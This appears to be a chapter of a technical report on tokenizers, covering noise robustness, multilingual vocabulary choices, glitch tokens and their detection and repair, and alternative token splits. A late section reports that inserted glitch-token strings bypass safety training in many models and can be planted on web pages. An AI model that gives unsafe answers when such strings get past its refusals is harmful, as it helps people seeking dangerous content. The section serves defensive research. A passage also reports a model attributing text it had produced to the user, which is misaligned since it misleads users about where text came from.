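Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, compared two kinds of noise directly. They deleted words at random or replaced characters with random ones, and measured how quickly models got worse as the noise increased. Nine of the models were sentence-embedding models, which turn a whole sentence into one list of numbers so that programs can compare sentences by meaning. Their scores fell roughly according to this formula:

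score with noise / score without noise = e^(−kε)

Here ε is the share of words or characters that the noise affects, and k is the rate at which the model's score declines. For deleted words, k was between 1.41 and 1.57, so losing a tenth of the words left every model with about 86% of its score. For replaced characters, k ranged from 5.68 to 8.70. Replacing a tenth of the characters left one model with about 57% of its score and another with 42%.

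The fall is steeper partly because replacing a tenth of all characters damages about 41% of five-letter words. But this doesn't explain why the models differed so much more from one another, which Tao and colleagues attribute to tokenization. Deleting a word only removes its tokens, while changing a letter makes the tokenizer split the word again, and the new split depends on the vocabulary. At the same noise rate, replacing characters changed the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as deleting words. Models that shared a tokenizer also differed less from one another under character noise.

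Training also affects how well models handle missing words and character noise. Tao and colleagues compared eight models with different earlier training and found that their scores fell at very different rates when words were missing. After the researchers trained all eight to give similar sentences similar numerical representations, the rates became almost identical. The same training only partly narrowed the differences under character noise. Adding noise to the training text improved accuracy on noisy text by up to 19% without lowering it on clean text.

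The same pattern appeared in 18 language models, but it was weaker. The models' results varied by 2.0% around their average when words were missing and by 4.8% when characters changed. Even under character noise, the choice of model explained less than 5% of the variation in how strongly noise affected the output. The rest came mostly from differences between the sentences, so the tokenizer can't have been a large factor in this test.

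### Styled letters and the cost of normalizing them

Styled letters caused by far the largest drop in TokSuite, 0.53 on average. Each of these letters has its own Unicode code point, so a word in circled letters shares no tokens with the ordinary word.

The tokenizer from XGLM, a multilingual model from Meta, mostly avoids this problem. It first applies a form of Unicode normalization called NFKC, which turns many styled letters into plain ones. The model trained with this tokenizer had a drop of only 0.11. Meta's released XGLM model, which was trained differently, had the same drop, so the normalization is very likely responsible.

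NFKC can undo some styles, but not upside-down letters, added accents, or spaces and hyphens between letters. In a group of tests covering such changes and changes in capitalization, XGLM's tokenizer did worst of the fourteen, with a drop of 0.53.

Normalization also destroys information. NFKC turns a superscript 2 into an ordinary 2, so "5²" and "52" become the same input. The model can't write a superscript 2 either, because its vocabulary no longer contains one. NFKC is therefore a poor choice for a model that has to handle formulas, though it may suit a safety filter, which only needs to recognize harmful content.

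### Does tokenizer design matter more than scale?

Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that tokenizer design affects robustness more than model size or the amount of training. Their main evidence is a set of three models with Llama 3.2's tokenizer. At 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, the average drops were 0.26, 0.26 and 0.22, while accuracy on the original questions rose from 0.78 to 0.87 and then 0.93.

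That conclusion is too strong, because chance could account for much of the tokenizers' ranking. When Altıntaş and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter model three times from different random values, the average drop ranged from 0.24 to 0.27, and thirteen of the fourteen tokenizers fall between 0.22 and 0.27. They did find statistically significant differences between tokenizers, but those tests show only that the differences would probably hold for other questions, not whether they would hold if the models were retrained.

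Size also helped with some problems. In English, the drop from noise fell from 0.20 in the smallest model to 0.09 in the largest.

The released models are the strongest evidence against the conclusion. Qwen3-8B had a drop of 0.11, which is 0.15 lower than that of TokSuite's model with the same tokenizer. That gap is larger than the 0.10 between the best and worst tokenizers in TokSuite. The two models scored almost the same on the original questions, 0.87 and 0.88, so low accuracy there can't explain the gap. Google's Gemma 2 9B likewise had a drop of 0.13, half that of TokSuite's model with its tokenizer. Something other than the tokenizer reduced these drops, but we can't tell whether it was the released models' larger size or their far greater amount of training.

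The claim fits styled letters much better. The drop there stayed between 0.57 and 0.60 at all three sizes. Every released model tested except XGLM (0.11) had a drop of at least 0.28.

All of this applies to base models choosing between four answers to easy questions. TokSuite didn't test whether a chatbot that writes long answers would have the same problems.

### Changing one thing at a time

TokSuite's tokenizers differ in many ways at once, including vocabulary size, training text, normalization and splitting rules, so its results can't show which of these matters. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut, 2026) separates these factors by comparing 25 pairs of tokenizers, each pair differing in a single choice. The models had 1.27 billion parameters and were trained on about 9.2 billion tokens. Nearly all the vocabularies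 had about 128,000 entries.

The researchers measured how well each model predicted the same sentences in 31 languages, using bits per byte:

bits per byte = −log₂(probability that the model assigns to the text) / number of bytes in the text

If a model assigns a ten-byte text a probability of 1 in 1,024, its score is 10 bits, or 1 bit per byte. Lower is better. The measure divides by bytes rather than tokens, so it allows a fair comparison between tokenizers.

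The table shows ten of the comparisons. The baseline is a BPE tokenizer that uses GPT-4o's pre-tokenization rule and was trained on a mixture of English, 30 other languages, math and code.

| Change to the baseline tokenizer | Change in bits per byte (average of 31 languages) |
|---|---|
| Train it on English only | +0.0386 |
| Use Unigram instead of BPE | +0.0323 |
| Train it on only the 6 languages with the most data | +0.0202 |
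| Train it mostly on code | +0.0189 |
| Allow tokens that span several words | +0.0130 |
| Split only at spaces | +0.0049 |
| Keep every punctuation mark separate | +0.0048 |
| Group digits from the right | +0.0030 |
| Use GPT-2's pre-tokenization rule | −0.0018 |
| Apply NFC normalization | −0.0019 |

Differences below about 0.0033 could come from the random values at the start of training, and 18 of the 25 comparisons exceeded that. Training the tokenizer only on English had the largest effect, an increase of 0.0386, which means the model assigned each byte about 2.6% less probability on average. The result for Unigram is less certain because Meister and colleagues used a version of its training program that has a reputation for performing worse than the original.

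Grouping digits from the right, which helps with addition, had no clear effect on how well the models predicted ordinary text. NFC normalization merges the two encodings of "é" but, unlike NFKC, keeps styled letters and other differences that a reader could see. It slightly improved the results in all three pairs where it was tested, and in two of them the improvement was larger than chance would explain.

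Two of the three English-only comparisons used defective tokenizers. Their BPE training began with only the bytes in the training text, not all 256, so the vocabularies lacked 32 of the 128 byte values that the researchers tested, including the opening curly brace. When Meister and colleagues rebuilt a third tokenizer that had the same defect, the repaired version scored 0.009 bits per byte worse. The defect had made the tokenizer look better than it was, perhaps because the model didn't have to predict the bytes that the tokenizer couldn't encode. The two comparisons with defective tokenizers therefore probably understate the harm of training a tokenizer on English alone. The figure in the table comes from the repaired tokenizer.

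### Different languages need different tokenizers

The averages hide large differences between languages. Sixteen of the study's 54 tokenizers were each the best choice for at least one language. The choice of tokenizer generally mattered most for languages with little text in the model's training data. Leaving a language out of the tokenizer's training text made the model worse at that language in all 31 cases. Bits per byte increased most for Chinese, by 0.264, followed by Korean, by 0.088.

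When Meister and colleagues extended the tokenizer's training text from six languages to 31, predictions improved for 30 languages, and the change for English was too small to distinguish from chance.

Meister and colleagues tried two ways of giving languages with little data a larger share of the tokenizer's training text, and both made the results for those languages worse. In the more extreme version, Tamil got the largest share. The new tokenizer needed only 38% as many tokens for Tamil text, but the model's score for Tamil worsened by 0.267 bits per byte, more than for any other language.

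About half of that increase disappeared when the model trained on fresh text instead of seeing the same documents two or three times. The researchers suspect that longer, more specific tokens occur in too few contexts for the model to learn them well. But tokens that were rare in training accounted for at most 14% of the increase, so the cause is still unclear. For now, they recommend giving each language the same share of the tokenizer's training text as it has of the model's.

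### Paying more tokens for the same sentence

A tokenizer usually uses more tokens for the same content in some languages than in others. Petrov and colleagues drew attention to this unfairness in 2023. The same year, Ahia and colleagues reported that it led to large differences in what people pay to use commercial models, since companies usually charge by the token.

Altıntaş and colleagues measured the differences for newer tokenizers, using the same sentences in each language. The table gives the number of tokens relative to English.

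| Tokenizer | Italian | Turkish | Chinese | Farsi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2.02 | 2.45 | 3.21 | 5.35 |
| GPT-4o | 1.47 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 1.55 |
| XGLM | 1.24 | 1.12 | 1.15 | 1.21 |
| ByT5 (bytes) | 1.19 | 1.12 | 0.94 | 1.72 |

GPT-4o's tokenizer is much fairer than GPT-2's, but at the same price per token, a Farsi text still costs 55% more than its English translation. The extra tokens also take up space in the model's context window, the most text it can process at once. A Farsi text that fills a 4,096-token window would take only about 770 tokens in English with GPT-2's tokenizer, and about 2,640 with GPT-4o's.

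Using bytes doesn't make sentences equally long across languages. The sentences that Meister and colleagues used averaged 124 bytes in Chinese, 159 in German and 356 in Bengali. The Chinese sentences are short because they need few characters.

The effect on accuracy is harder to pin down. Developers usually set the length of training in tokens, so a language that needs more tokens gets less text into the same budget. When Meister and colleagues left a language out of the tokenizer's training text, the model typically trained on only 82% as much text in that language. Having less text explains part of the harm to accuracy. After the researchers adjusted for this, models still did worse on languages whose words the tokenizer split into more pieces, but bytes per token, a common measure of a tokenizer's efficiency, no longer clearly predicted the results.

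Fewer tokens don't guarantee a better model, as the Tamil experiment showed. TokSuite also found no significant relationship between token counts and robustness. TokenMonster had the smallest average drop, even though it needed more than nine times as many tokens for Farsi as for English.

### How much attention a tokenizer deserves

A position paper from January 2026 called the tokenizer a core design decision. The experiments support this most clearly for models that serve many languages. Reusing an English tokenizer for such a model makes it worse in nearly every language, and slower and more expensive for many users. Normalization also deserves a deliberate choice, because it largely determines whether a model can read styled letters and tell "5²" from "52".

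The case is weaker for choices between similar modern tokenizers. Most changes to the pre-tokenization rule had little effect on how well models predicted text, and most of TokSuite's tokenizers were about equally robust. More or better training may help with typos and unusual formatting as much as a different tokenizer would.

Choosing a tokenizer carefully doesn't have to take much compute. Meister and colleagues calculated nine simple statistics for each tokenizer, such as the number of tokens per word, without training a language model. Measured separately for each language, these statistics predicted which of two tokenizers would lead to the better model in 89% of pairs, compared with 74% when they used one overall value per tokenizer.

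## Glitch tokens: vocabulary entries the model barely learned

A vocabulary can score well on overall statistics such as tokens per word and still contain *under-trained tokens*, which occur so rarely in a model's training text that the model never learns what they stand for. When someone types the matching string, the tokenizer produces the token as usual, but the model may ignore it, treat it as an unrelated word or write nonsense. Researchers call a token that makes a model behave abnormally a *glitch token*, whatever the cause.

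### " SolidGoldMagikarp"

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found the most famous glitch tokens by accident in early 2023. They had sorted the embeddings of GPT-2 and related models into clusters to see whether tokens with similar meanings lie close together, then looked up the token nearest the center of each cluster. They kept getting the same few odd strings, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", which mostly didn't belong to the cluster whose center they were nearest. These tokens lay close to the average of all 50,257 embeddings in the vocabulary.

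When Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". It repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182". Depending on the token, a version of GPT-3 wrote that it couldn't hear the user, spelled out an unrelated word or answered "You're a jerk." It sometimes gave different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most probable token. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that several answers were almost equally probable and that rounding errors decided between them.

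They then asked GPT-3 to repeat every token in the vocabulary, and gave ChatGPT the few thousand that GPT-3 got wrong. ChatGPT failed to repeat 374 of them, and Rumbelow and Watkins judged 133 of these to be truly strange. The other 241 were mostly pieces of familiar words, which ChatGPT completed instead of repeating. For example, it turned "bsite" into "website".

Other people soon traced many of the strings to their sources. SolidGoldMagikarp and TheNitromeFan were the usernames of two of the most active members of a Reddit community that counts upwards, one number per comment. Other tokens came from add-ons for Kerbal Space Program and Minecraft, or from the mobile game Puzzle & Dragons. The usernames probably appeared often enough in the tokenizer's training text to get their own tokens, but OpenAI probably left most of those comments out of the model's training text. OpenAI hasn't published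 the data, so this explanation is a guess, but it fits the strings well.

Whether a glitch token appears depends on the exact characters in the text, including spaces. In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked an OpenAI model about the game studio Nitrome. The model answered sensibly when the tokenizer split the name into "Nit" and "rome". When they deleted the space before the name, the tokenizer produced the single token "TheNitrome", and the model wrote about curry dishes.

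### How a token misses its training

Suppose developers build the first section's toy vocabulary from the words "low", "lower", "newest" and "widest", then remove every page containing "widest" from the model's training text. The letters "i" and "d" (tokens 8 and 9) occur in none of the other words, so the model never receives them during training, even though they are still in the vocabulary.

Training adjusts the embeddings of the tokens in each input, so it never adjusts these two in response to text. They stay at their random starting values, or shrink toward zero if the developers use *weight decay*, a common technique that slightly shrinks a model's numbers at every step. Either way, the embedding of "i" contains no information about the letter.

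Models also have trouble writing a glitch token, for a separate reason. A model's last layer has a table with one row per token, the *output embeddings*, which it uses to score every vocabulary entry as a possible next token. At each step, training lowers the scores of the tokens that weren't the right answer. The glitch token is never the right answer, so training only makes it less likely. Asking a model to repeat the token is an effective test because the model hasn't learned to read it and has learned not to write it.

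Some models, including GPT-2, use *tied* embeddings, meaning that one table serves as both the input and output embeddings. Training does change an unused token's row in these models, but only in ways that make the model less likely to output that token.

BPE can also produce under-trained tokens when the two bodies of text match, because it keeps leftover fragments such as "es" in the toy vocabulary.

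A model tends to have many more under-trained tokens when its training data differs from its tokenizer's. Land and Bartolo looked for such tokens in three models that use the GPT-NeoX tokenizer. They confirmed 10 in GPT-NeoX 20B and 14 in Pythia 6.7B, which were trained on the same data as the tokenizer, but 178 in OLMo, which was trained on different data. Other models that use GPT-2's tokenizer also had more under-trained tokens than GPT-2. For example, they confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" as under-trained in GPT-J and Phi-2, but not in GPT-2.

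A single document can create a glitch token, because BPE counts every occurrence of a pair, even if they all come from the same document. The training text of StarCoder2, a family of coding models, is public, so Land and Bartolo could trace some of its tokens to their sources. One Java file repeated a long run of placeholder text to demonstrate very long variable names, and several fragments of it became tokens. A list of Wordle solutions sorted by dialect produced "Ostschwizertütsch", a word for eastern Swiss German. *From Where Words Come* (2026) attributes 44% of StarCoder2's under-trained tokens to variable names and parts of them, and argues that developers could prevent many of these tokens by giving large code repositories less influence over the merges.

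Processing errors also end up in the vocabulary. Yi 9B's has entries such as "nConsequently", probably because software dropped the backslash from "\n", the code for a new line.

Land and Bartolo recommend using the same preprocessing for the tokenizer's training text, the model's training text and users' input, and checking for under-trained tokens after a small trial run. Changing what BPE may merge can also help. *MUTANT* (2025) compared two tokenizers for Indian languages that shared the first 90% of their vocabulary. One filled the last 10% with ordinary subwords and the other with multi-word tokens. The model with multi-word tokens had far fewer under-trained tokens. But Meister and colleagues found that multi-word tokens made models slightly worse at predicting text, so a model with fewer under-trained tokens isn't necessarily better.

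### Finding under-trained tokens

Land and Bartolo's detection method uses the model's own embeddings, so it doesn't require the training data. It first sets aside tokens that a prompt can't test. Some represent only part of a character. Others are unreachable, meaning that converting the token to text and tokenizing that text again produces a different token. In Cohere's Command R models, more than 1,400 emoji tokens that the developers had added by hand were unreachable.

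The next step ranks the remaining tokens by how untrained they look. For the output embeddings, the method needs a few reference tokens that are certainly unused. Byte values 245 to 255 are convenient, because they never occur in UTF-8 text, and many vocabularies also have reserved entries that no text contains. The average of their output embeddings is the reference:

u = (sum of the output embeddings of the reference tokens) / (number of reference tokens)

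The method then measures how far the output embedding E of each token points away from u:

distance = 1 − (E · u) / (‖E‖ × ‖u‖)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and ‖E‖ is the *norm* of E, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The distance is 0 if E and u point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. Training pushes all unused tokens in much the same direction, so a distance near 0 suggests that the model barely learned the token.

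If the embeddings aren't tied, the norm of a token's input embedding is a simpler measure, and it needs no reference tokens. With weight decay, this norm falls toward zero for unused tokens.

Finally, the method tests the most suspicious 2% of tokens with repetitive prompts that would make an ordinary token almost certain to come next. If the model gives a token less than a 1% probability on every prompt, the method counts it as a confirmed glitch token.

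Land and Bartolo could check the method on OLMo because its training data is public. The embedding measures correlated closely with how often each token had occurred in training, even for common tokens. They also ran the prompt test on all 49,575 suitable tokens. Of the 191 that failed, 175 were in the 2% that the embedding measures had flagged as most suspicious.

| Model | Vocabulary | Tested | Confirmed | Confirmed share of vocabulary |
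|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 | 0.02% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 | 0.06% |
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 | 0.13% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 | 0.31% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 | 0.40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 | 1.23% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 | 1.62% |

Under-trained tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. The figure for Qwen1.5 is probably too low, since 83% of the tokens tested failed and the test covered only the first 2%. The two Gemma models have the same vocabulary but very different numbers of under-trained tokens, so the number depends on the model as well as the tokenizer.

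Without access to a model's weights, researchers can only prompt it to repeat suspicious strings. Land and Bartolo found that every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o mishandled many strings that were under-trained in open models with the same tokenizer. GPT-4o has a new vocabulary with its own problem tokens, including some that seem to come from Chinese lottery advertisements. Repetition tests can also reveal where a model came from. Mistral's "medium" model couldn't repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2, which supported a suspicion that Mistral had built it from Llama 2.

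### What the embeddings of gpt-oss suggest about GPT-5

In September 2025 Lennart Finke used this kind of evidence to study GPT-5's training data. OpenAI keeps GPT-5's weights secret, but it had just released the weights of its gpt-oss models, which use essentially the same vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, so unusual tokens in gpt-oss were good candidates to test on GPT-5. When Finke asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it answered with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people".

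Finke calculated the norms of the gpt-oss embeddings and found a group of tokens with low norms, as Land and Bartolo's method would predict. But many of the oddest tokens weren't in that group. Phrases from Chinese gambling and pornography sites, and pieces of Abkhaz and Armenian words, had norms of around 190 to 214. The highest norm of any English token was 247, for " accordingly".

Finke then asked GPT-5 and four smaller OpenAI models to translate the Chinese tokens with the highest norms, giving each model four attempts per token. Anthropic's Claude 4, which served as a control, always translated them correctly, so the phrases themselves weren't difficult. Of the 49 tokens Finke listed, GPT-5 got 18 right every time and 19 wrong every time.

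A model cannot learn the meaning of a token that never appears in its training text, so the correct translations are strong evidence that GPT-5's training text contained those phrases. The failures are weaker evidence that the other phrases were missing, because a model can also fail to learn a token that appeared a few times.

The translations don't show where the phrases came from. The models more often recognized phrases that had more search results on the code-sharing site GitHub (a correlation of 0.45). GitHub has both spam and lists of phrases for content filters to block, so GPT-5 may have learned the vocabulary of pornography sites partly from those lists. Finke noted that phrases with many results on GitHub may simply be more common everywhere.

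The high norms are still a puzzle. If weight decay shrinks unused embeddings, these should have been small. Some of the tokens evidently occurred in training, but that can't fully explain the norms, because the tokens that GPT-5 never translated also had high ones. Land and Bartolo had warned that norms depend on how developers apply weight decay. The first version of OLMo, for instance, didn't apply it to the embeddings, and its input norms couldn't be used to identify unused tokens.

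### Why some counts are 40 times higher

Other detectors rely on the model's behavior. Li and colleagues asked seven models to repeat each token, spell it and give its length, and counted a token as a glitch if the model failed any of the three tasks. They found 7,895 glitch tokens among 182,517. Because these tokens tended to lie close together in the embedding space, Li and colleagues built GlitchHunter, which searches for suspicious clusters and tests only the tokens in them. It needed 73% fewer queries than testing every token, but found only 63% of the glitch tokens on average. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for tokens that make the model's prediction of the next token very uncertain.

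Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent counts in *GlitchPatch*. They ran all three tasks on every vocabulary entry of ten models and found 22,026 glitch tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, or 17.17% of the vocabulary. Land and Bartolo had confirmed 556 in Llama 3 8B, whose vocabulary is the same size.

The spelling and length tasks account for nearly half of this gap. Of the 22,026 tokens, 5,447 failed only the length task, and another 4,846 failed the spelling task but not the repetition task. That leaves 11,733 tokens that the model couldn't repeat, which is still 21 times as many as Land and Bartolo confirmed.

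The repetition tests differ too. Tang and colleagues required an exact copy, so answering "website" for "bsite" would count as a failure. Land and Bartolo's test counts a token only if the model gives it a near-zero probability on every one of several prompts. They tested only 2% of the vocabulary, but that probably matters less, since testing all of OLMo's vocabulary added just 16 tokens. The same gap appears in Llama 2 7B. *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) counted 4,743 repetition failures in the chat version, while Land and Bartolo confirmed 20 under-trained tokens in the base model.

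Failing to spell a token or count its letters doesn't show that the model barely saw it, because models often make these mistakes with common words too. Tang and colleagues point out that at least 80% of each vocabulary passes the length task, so a general inability to count doesn't fully explain the failures. But some tokens are longer, and models have more trouble counting the letters in longer strings. The larger Llama 3.1 70B also had only 15,878 glitch tokens with the same vocabulary, which suggests that the tests partly measure general ability.

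The 17% figure is therefore best read as the share of tokens that Llama 3.1 8B mishandles in at least one simple task. The share of tokens that hardly appeared in its training data is probably closer to half a percent.

### Replacing a glitch token with ordinary ones

If a model can't process a token properly, software can encode the same string with other tokens. The obvious way is to delete the merge rule that creates the bad token, but this created more glitch tokens than it fixed in both models that Tang and colleagues tested, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.8-27B. It fixed 37% and 41% of the glitch tokens, respectively, but broke 10% and 6% of the normal ones, and there are many more normal tokens.

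Deleting the merge that creates a glitch token can also break longer tokens built from it. In the toy tokenizer, deleting the merge that creates "es" would remove a fragment the model never saw, but the next merge joins "es" and "t" into "est". Without "es", the tokenizer can't build "est", and "newest" splits into single letters. In Qwen3.8-27B, "rastructure" was a glitch token and also a step in building "Infrastructure". Deleting its merge split "Infrastructure" into three tokens, and the model then failed the tests on that word.

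GlitchPatch leaves the tokenizer unchanged and edits its output. It finds the IDs of known glitch tokens and replaces each with a sequence of normal tokens that spells the same text. This relies on models being able to process words split in ways the tokenizer wouldn't normally produce.

Choosing the replacement takes a search, which developers run once per model. GlitchPatch lists the possible splits as paths through the string, using only tokens that passed all three tasks. It ranks them with a quick estimate of how often each piece, and each pair of neighboring pieces, causes errors. It then tries the best eight on the model. A split must first pass one repetition, one spelling and one length question. GlitchPatch scores those that pass on 12 further questions:

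score = (failures fixed) / 12 − 2 × (new failures) / (questions passed before) − 0.02 × (added tokens) / 8

Suppose the model originally passed 4 of the 12 questions. A replacement with two added tokens fixes 7 of the 8 failures but causes one new failure. Its score is 7/12 − 2 × 1/4 − 0.02 × 2/8, or about 0.08, just above the minimum of 0.05. The one new failure almost cancels out the seven repairs. The winning split must also pass four more questions, or GlitchPatch keeps the original token.

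GlitchPatch fixed an average of 85.10% of the glitch tokens in each of the ten models, ranging from 80.50% to 91.04%. The average share of glitch tokens in the vocabularies fell from 14.88% to 2.27%. Normal tokens kept their numbers, so none of them could get worse when tested alone. Performance on questions about the text around a replaced token also barely changed.

The search matters because breaking every glitch token into single characters or bytes fixed only about half of them, even without a limit on length. In Qwen3.8-27B, 5% of the glitch tokens had no usable alternative to find, mainly because they were already single bytes or very short.

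Tang and colleagues also tested five models on tasks unlike the ones used in the search: answering questions about names containing glitch tokens, copying whole sentences and completing code. Average accuracy rose from 45.2% to 67.8%, which still leaves many more errors than the 85% fix rate might suggest.

### Repairs inside the model

Earlier methods change the model itself. *GlitchProber* (2024) compares the model's internal activity on glitch tokens and normal ones, and corrects unusual values while the model runs. GlitchCleaner, by Fan and colleagues, adds small trained components, less than 0.1% of the model's size, that switch on only when the input contains a known glitch token. *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), by several of GlitchPatch's developers, introduced GlitchEdit, which mixes a glitch token's embedding with those of nearby normal tokens.

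| Method | Average fix rate in its developers' tests | Average fix rate in the GlitchPatch tests | Slowdown in the GlitchPatch tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | 50% | 25% | about 9% |
| GlitchEdit | – | 58% | none |
| GlitchCleaner | 87% | 71% | about 1% |
| GlitchPatch | 85% | 85% | under 0.1% |

The two columns of fix rates come from different models and different tests. *GlitchProber* covers five older models. Fan and colleagues trained GlitchCleaner on glitch tokens, using the same repetition prompts that had identified them, and then tested it on those tokens, which is an easy test to pass. The GlitchPatch results use separate prompts for the search and the final test, but they come from the developers of the winning method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

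Changing a model's internals can also damage its other abilities. Fan and colleagues report that GlitchProber lowered the Yi-6B model's score on a set of school math problems from 41% to 11%, while GlitchCleaner left it at 40%. They also measured a much larger slowdown for their own simple version of GlitchProber, from 66 tokens per second to 12.

A developer that controls the model can use any of these methods. GlitchPatch is the easiest to add to a model already in use, and to remove, because it only changes a list of numbers before it enters the model. But it needs a new search whenever the developer trains the model further. The searches took between 22 minutes and about two hours on eight graphics processors.

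### The "see the below" prompt

Some strange reactions to short texts have causes other than the vocabulary. In July 2026, a forum post titled *Opus 5 Glitch Text* reported that when a user sent Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 only the words "see the below" and a dash, Claude often wrote what looked like another person's message, such as a request for advice or part of a conversation. The poster first suspected that Claude was showing other users' prompts, then concluded that it was continuing the user's unfinished message, as a base model would. When asked where the text came from, Claude attributed it to the user.

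Others had mixed success reproducing this. One person reproduced it about 70% of the time, while another failed in more than 30 attempts on Anthropic's website and then succeeded through its API.

Tang and colleagues cite the post as evidence that glitch tokens persist in current models, but nothing in it links the behavior to a particular vocabulary entry. The prompt consists of very common English words, and variants such as "see the math proof below" had the same effect. One commenter suggested a likelier explanation, that the model failed to identify whose turn it was to write.

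### From nonsense to harm

Most documented effects of glitch tokens are errors. In the tests with names, sentences and code, the models failed at least one of the three tasks for 71% of the glitch tokens. These errors matter when the token is itself the subject of the task, such as in a product name or a program variable. An agent that miscopies a file name, for example, could carry out the wrong action.

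Such cases seem to be uncommon in ordinary use. Tang and colleagues found glitch tokens in only 1.9% of the problems in four standard benchmarks, even with their broad definition. The share was highest for programming problems, at 7.6%. GlitchPatch changed the input for 489 problems across the ten models but changed the result for only seven, improving five and worsening two.

An attacker could insert a glitch token on purpose without access to the token numbers. The tokenizer produces the token whenever it processes the right string, so the attacker only needs to type the string into a chat window or place it on a web page. Such a string can look ordinary, as "TheNitrome" does in Li and colleagues' example.

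The strongest claim of a safety risk comes from Tang and colleagues, who report that glitch tokens readily bypass safety training in many models and can also affect commercial systems and safety filters. GlitchEdit, the method they introduced, reduced the average rate of unsafe outputs from 96.36% to 2.87%. They informed nine providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

The later GlitchPatch tests found a much lower rate of unsafe answers. Tang and colleagues put randomly chosen glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models and had another AI model judge the answers. On average, the models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of the requests, ranging from 17.3% for Llama 3.1 70B to 30.9% for Mistral 7B. The difference from the earlier 96.36% suggests that the danger depends heavily on the choice of tokens, prompts and models.

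With GlitchPatch, the average fell from 23.4% to 6.1%, although the requests contained the same characters. The drop is fairly good evidence that the encoding of the inserted string affected the models' refusals. It doesn't show how much a glitch token adds to the risk, because Tang and colleagues don't report how often the models answered the same requests with no inserted string, or with a rare but well-learned word in its place. If the rate without an inserted string were close to 23%, the glitch tokens would have added little, and the repair would have made the models safer for some other reason.

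Glitch tokens may also be a poor guide to other failures. The forum post *nokens a potential method of investigating glitch tokens* proposes using them to study unwanted behavior, but lists this among the reasons against doing so. A model's behavior on tokens it never learned may be unrelated to its behavior on normal text, so training it to respond well to those tokens might not improve its responses to normal text. Researchers could test this by training a model to behave well on glitch tokens and measuring whether its answers to ordinary requests change.

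## How models handle the same text split differently

Replacing a glitch token with smaller tokens works only if the model can interpret a token sequence that probably never appeared in its training. Language models normally train only on canonical tokenizations, so a model trained with the toy tokenizer would always receive "lowest" as low + est, never as lo + w + es + t.

### Twenty benchmarks, three ways of splitting

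In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks, with the questions encoded as canonical tokens, randomly split tokens and single characters. The random splits only divided canonical tokens into smaller ones. The table shows how much of its ordinary score each model kept, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
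|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Scores generally fell further as the text was split more finely. The models that did best on ordinary text also kept the largest share of their scores. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Qwen2.5 fell from 87.3% to 81.2% when the text was split randomly and to 78.8% when it was split into single characters. OLMo 2 fell from 73.9% to 50.8% and 38.1% in the same two tests.

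As in TokSuite, guessing makes the weaker models look more tolerant of different splits than they are. When text was split into single characters, OLMo 2's score on PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical knowledge, fell from 78.2% to 53.2%. The lower score is 68% of the original, but only 3.2 points above the 50% expected from guessing.

All three models kept more of their scores on questions they answered in their own words than on multiple-choice questions. Zheng and colleagues suggest this is because the models wrote their answers in canonical tokens even when the question was split into single characters, so they had more normally tokenized text to work from as the answer got longer.

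### When another split works better

A different split sometimes works better than the canonical one. Zheng and colleagues built four tasks on which they expected a non-canonical split to help, and Llama 3.1 8B did better with it on all four.

| Task | Alternative split | Canonical | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count a letter in a word | Single characters | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| Write words whose initials spell a given acronym | Single characters | 49.7% | 57.4% |
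| Choose the right description of a piece of code | Single characters | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Add or subtract ten-digit numbers | Groups of three digits from the right | 36.5% | 70.2% |

The gain in arithmetic fits the earlier finding that grouping digits from the right lines up the columns. The gain on code is harder to explain, since describing what a program does seems to have little to do with spelling. Single characters don't even help with spelling in general. They lowered Llama 3.1's score from 68.0% to 52.7% on CUTE, a benchmark about manipulating letters, words and sentences. A developer would therefore need to know which split suits which question, a problem Zheng and colleagues leave open.

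Splitting a prompt in different ways could also produce varied attempts at the same problem. The usual way to vary them is to choose output tokens partly at random. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, instead split the prompt differently each time and always took the most probable next token. This solved some programming problems that the usual method missed, but for the same number of prompt tokens, both the usual method and adding typos to the prompt solved more overall.

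### Why instruction-tuned models cope

Base models handle text split into single characters much worse than instruction-tuned models do. When Zheng and colleagues gave the base versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 requests split this way, the models wrote near-gibberish. One reply to a request for a recipe began "I aam glade tio hear". At most 32% of the words in the output were among the 10,000 most common English words. Most of the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of instruction tuning, in which a model trains on example requests and answers.

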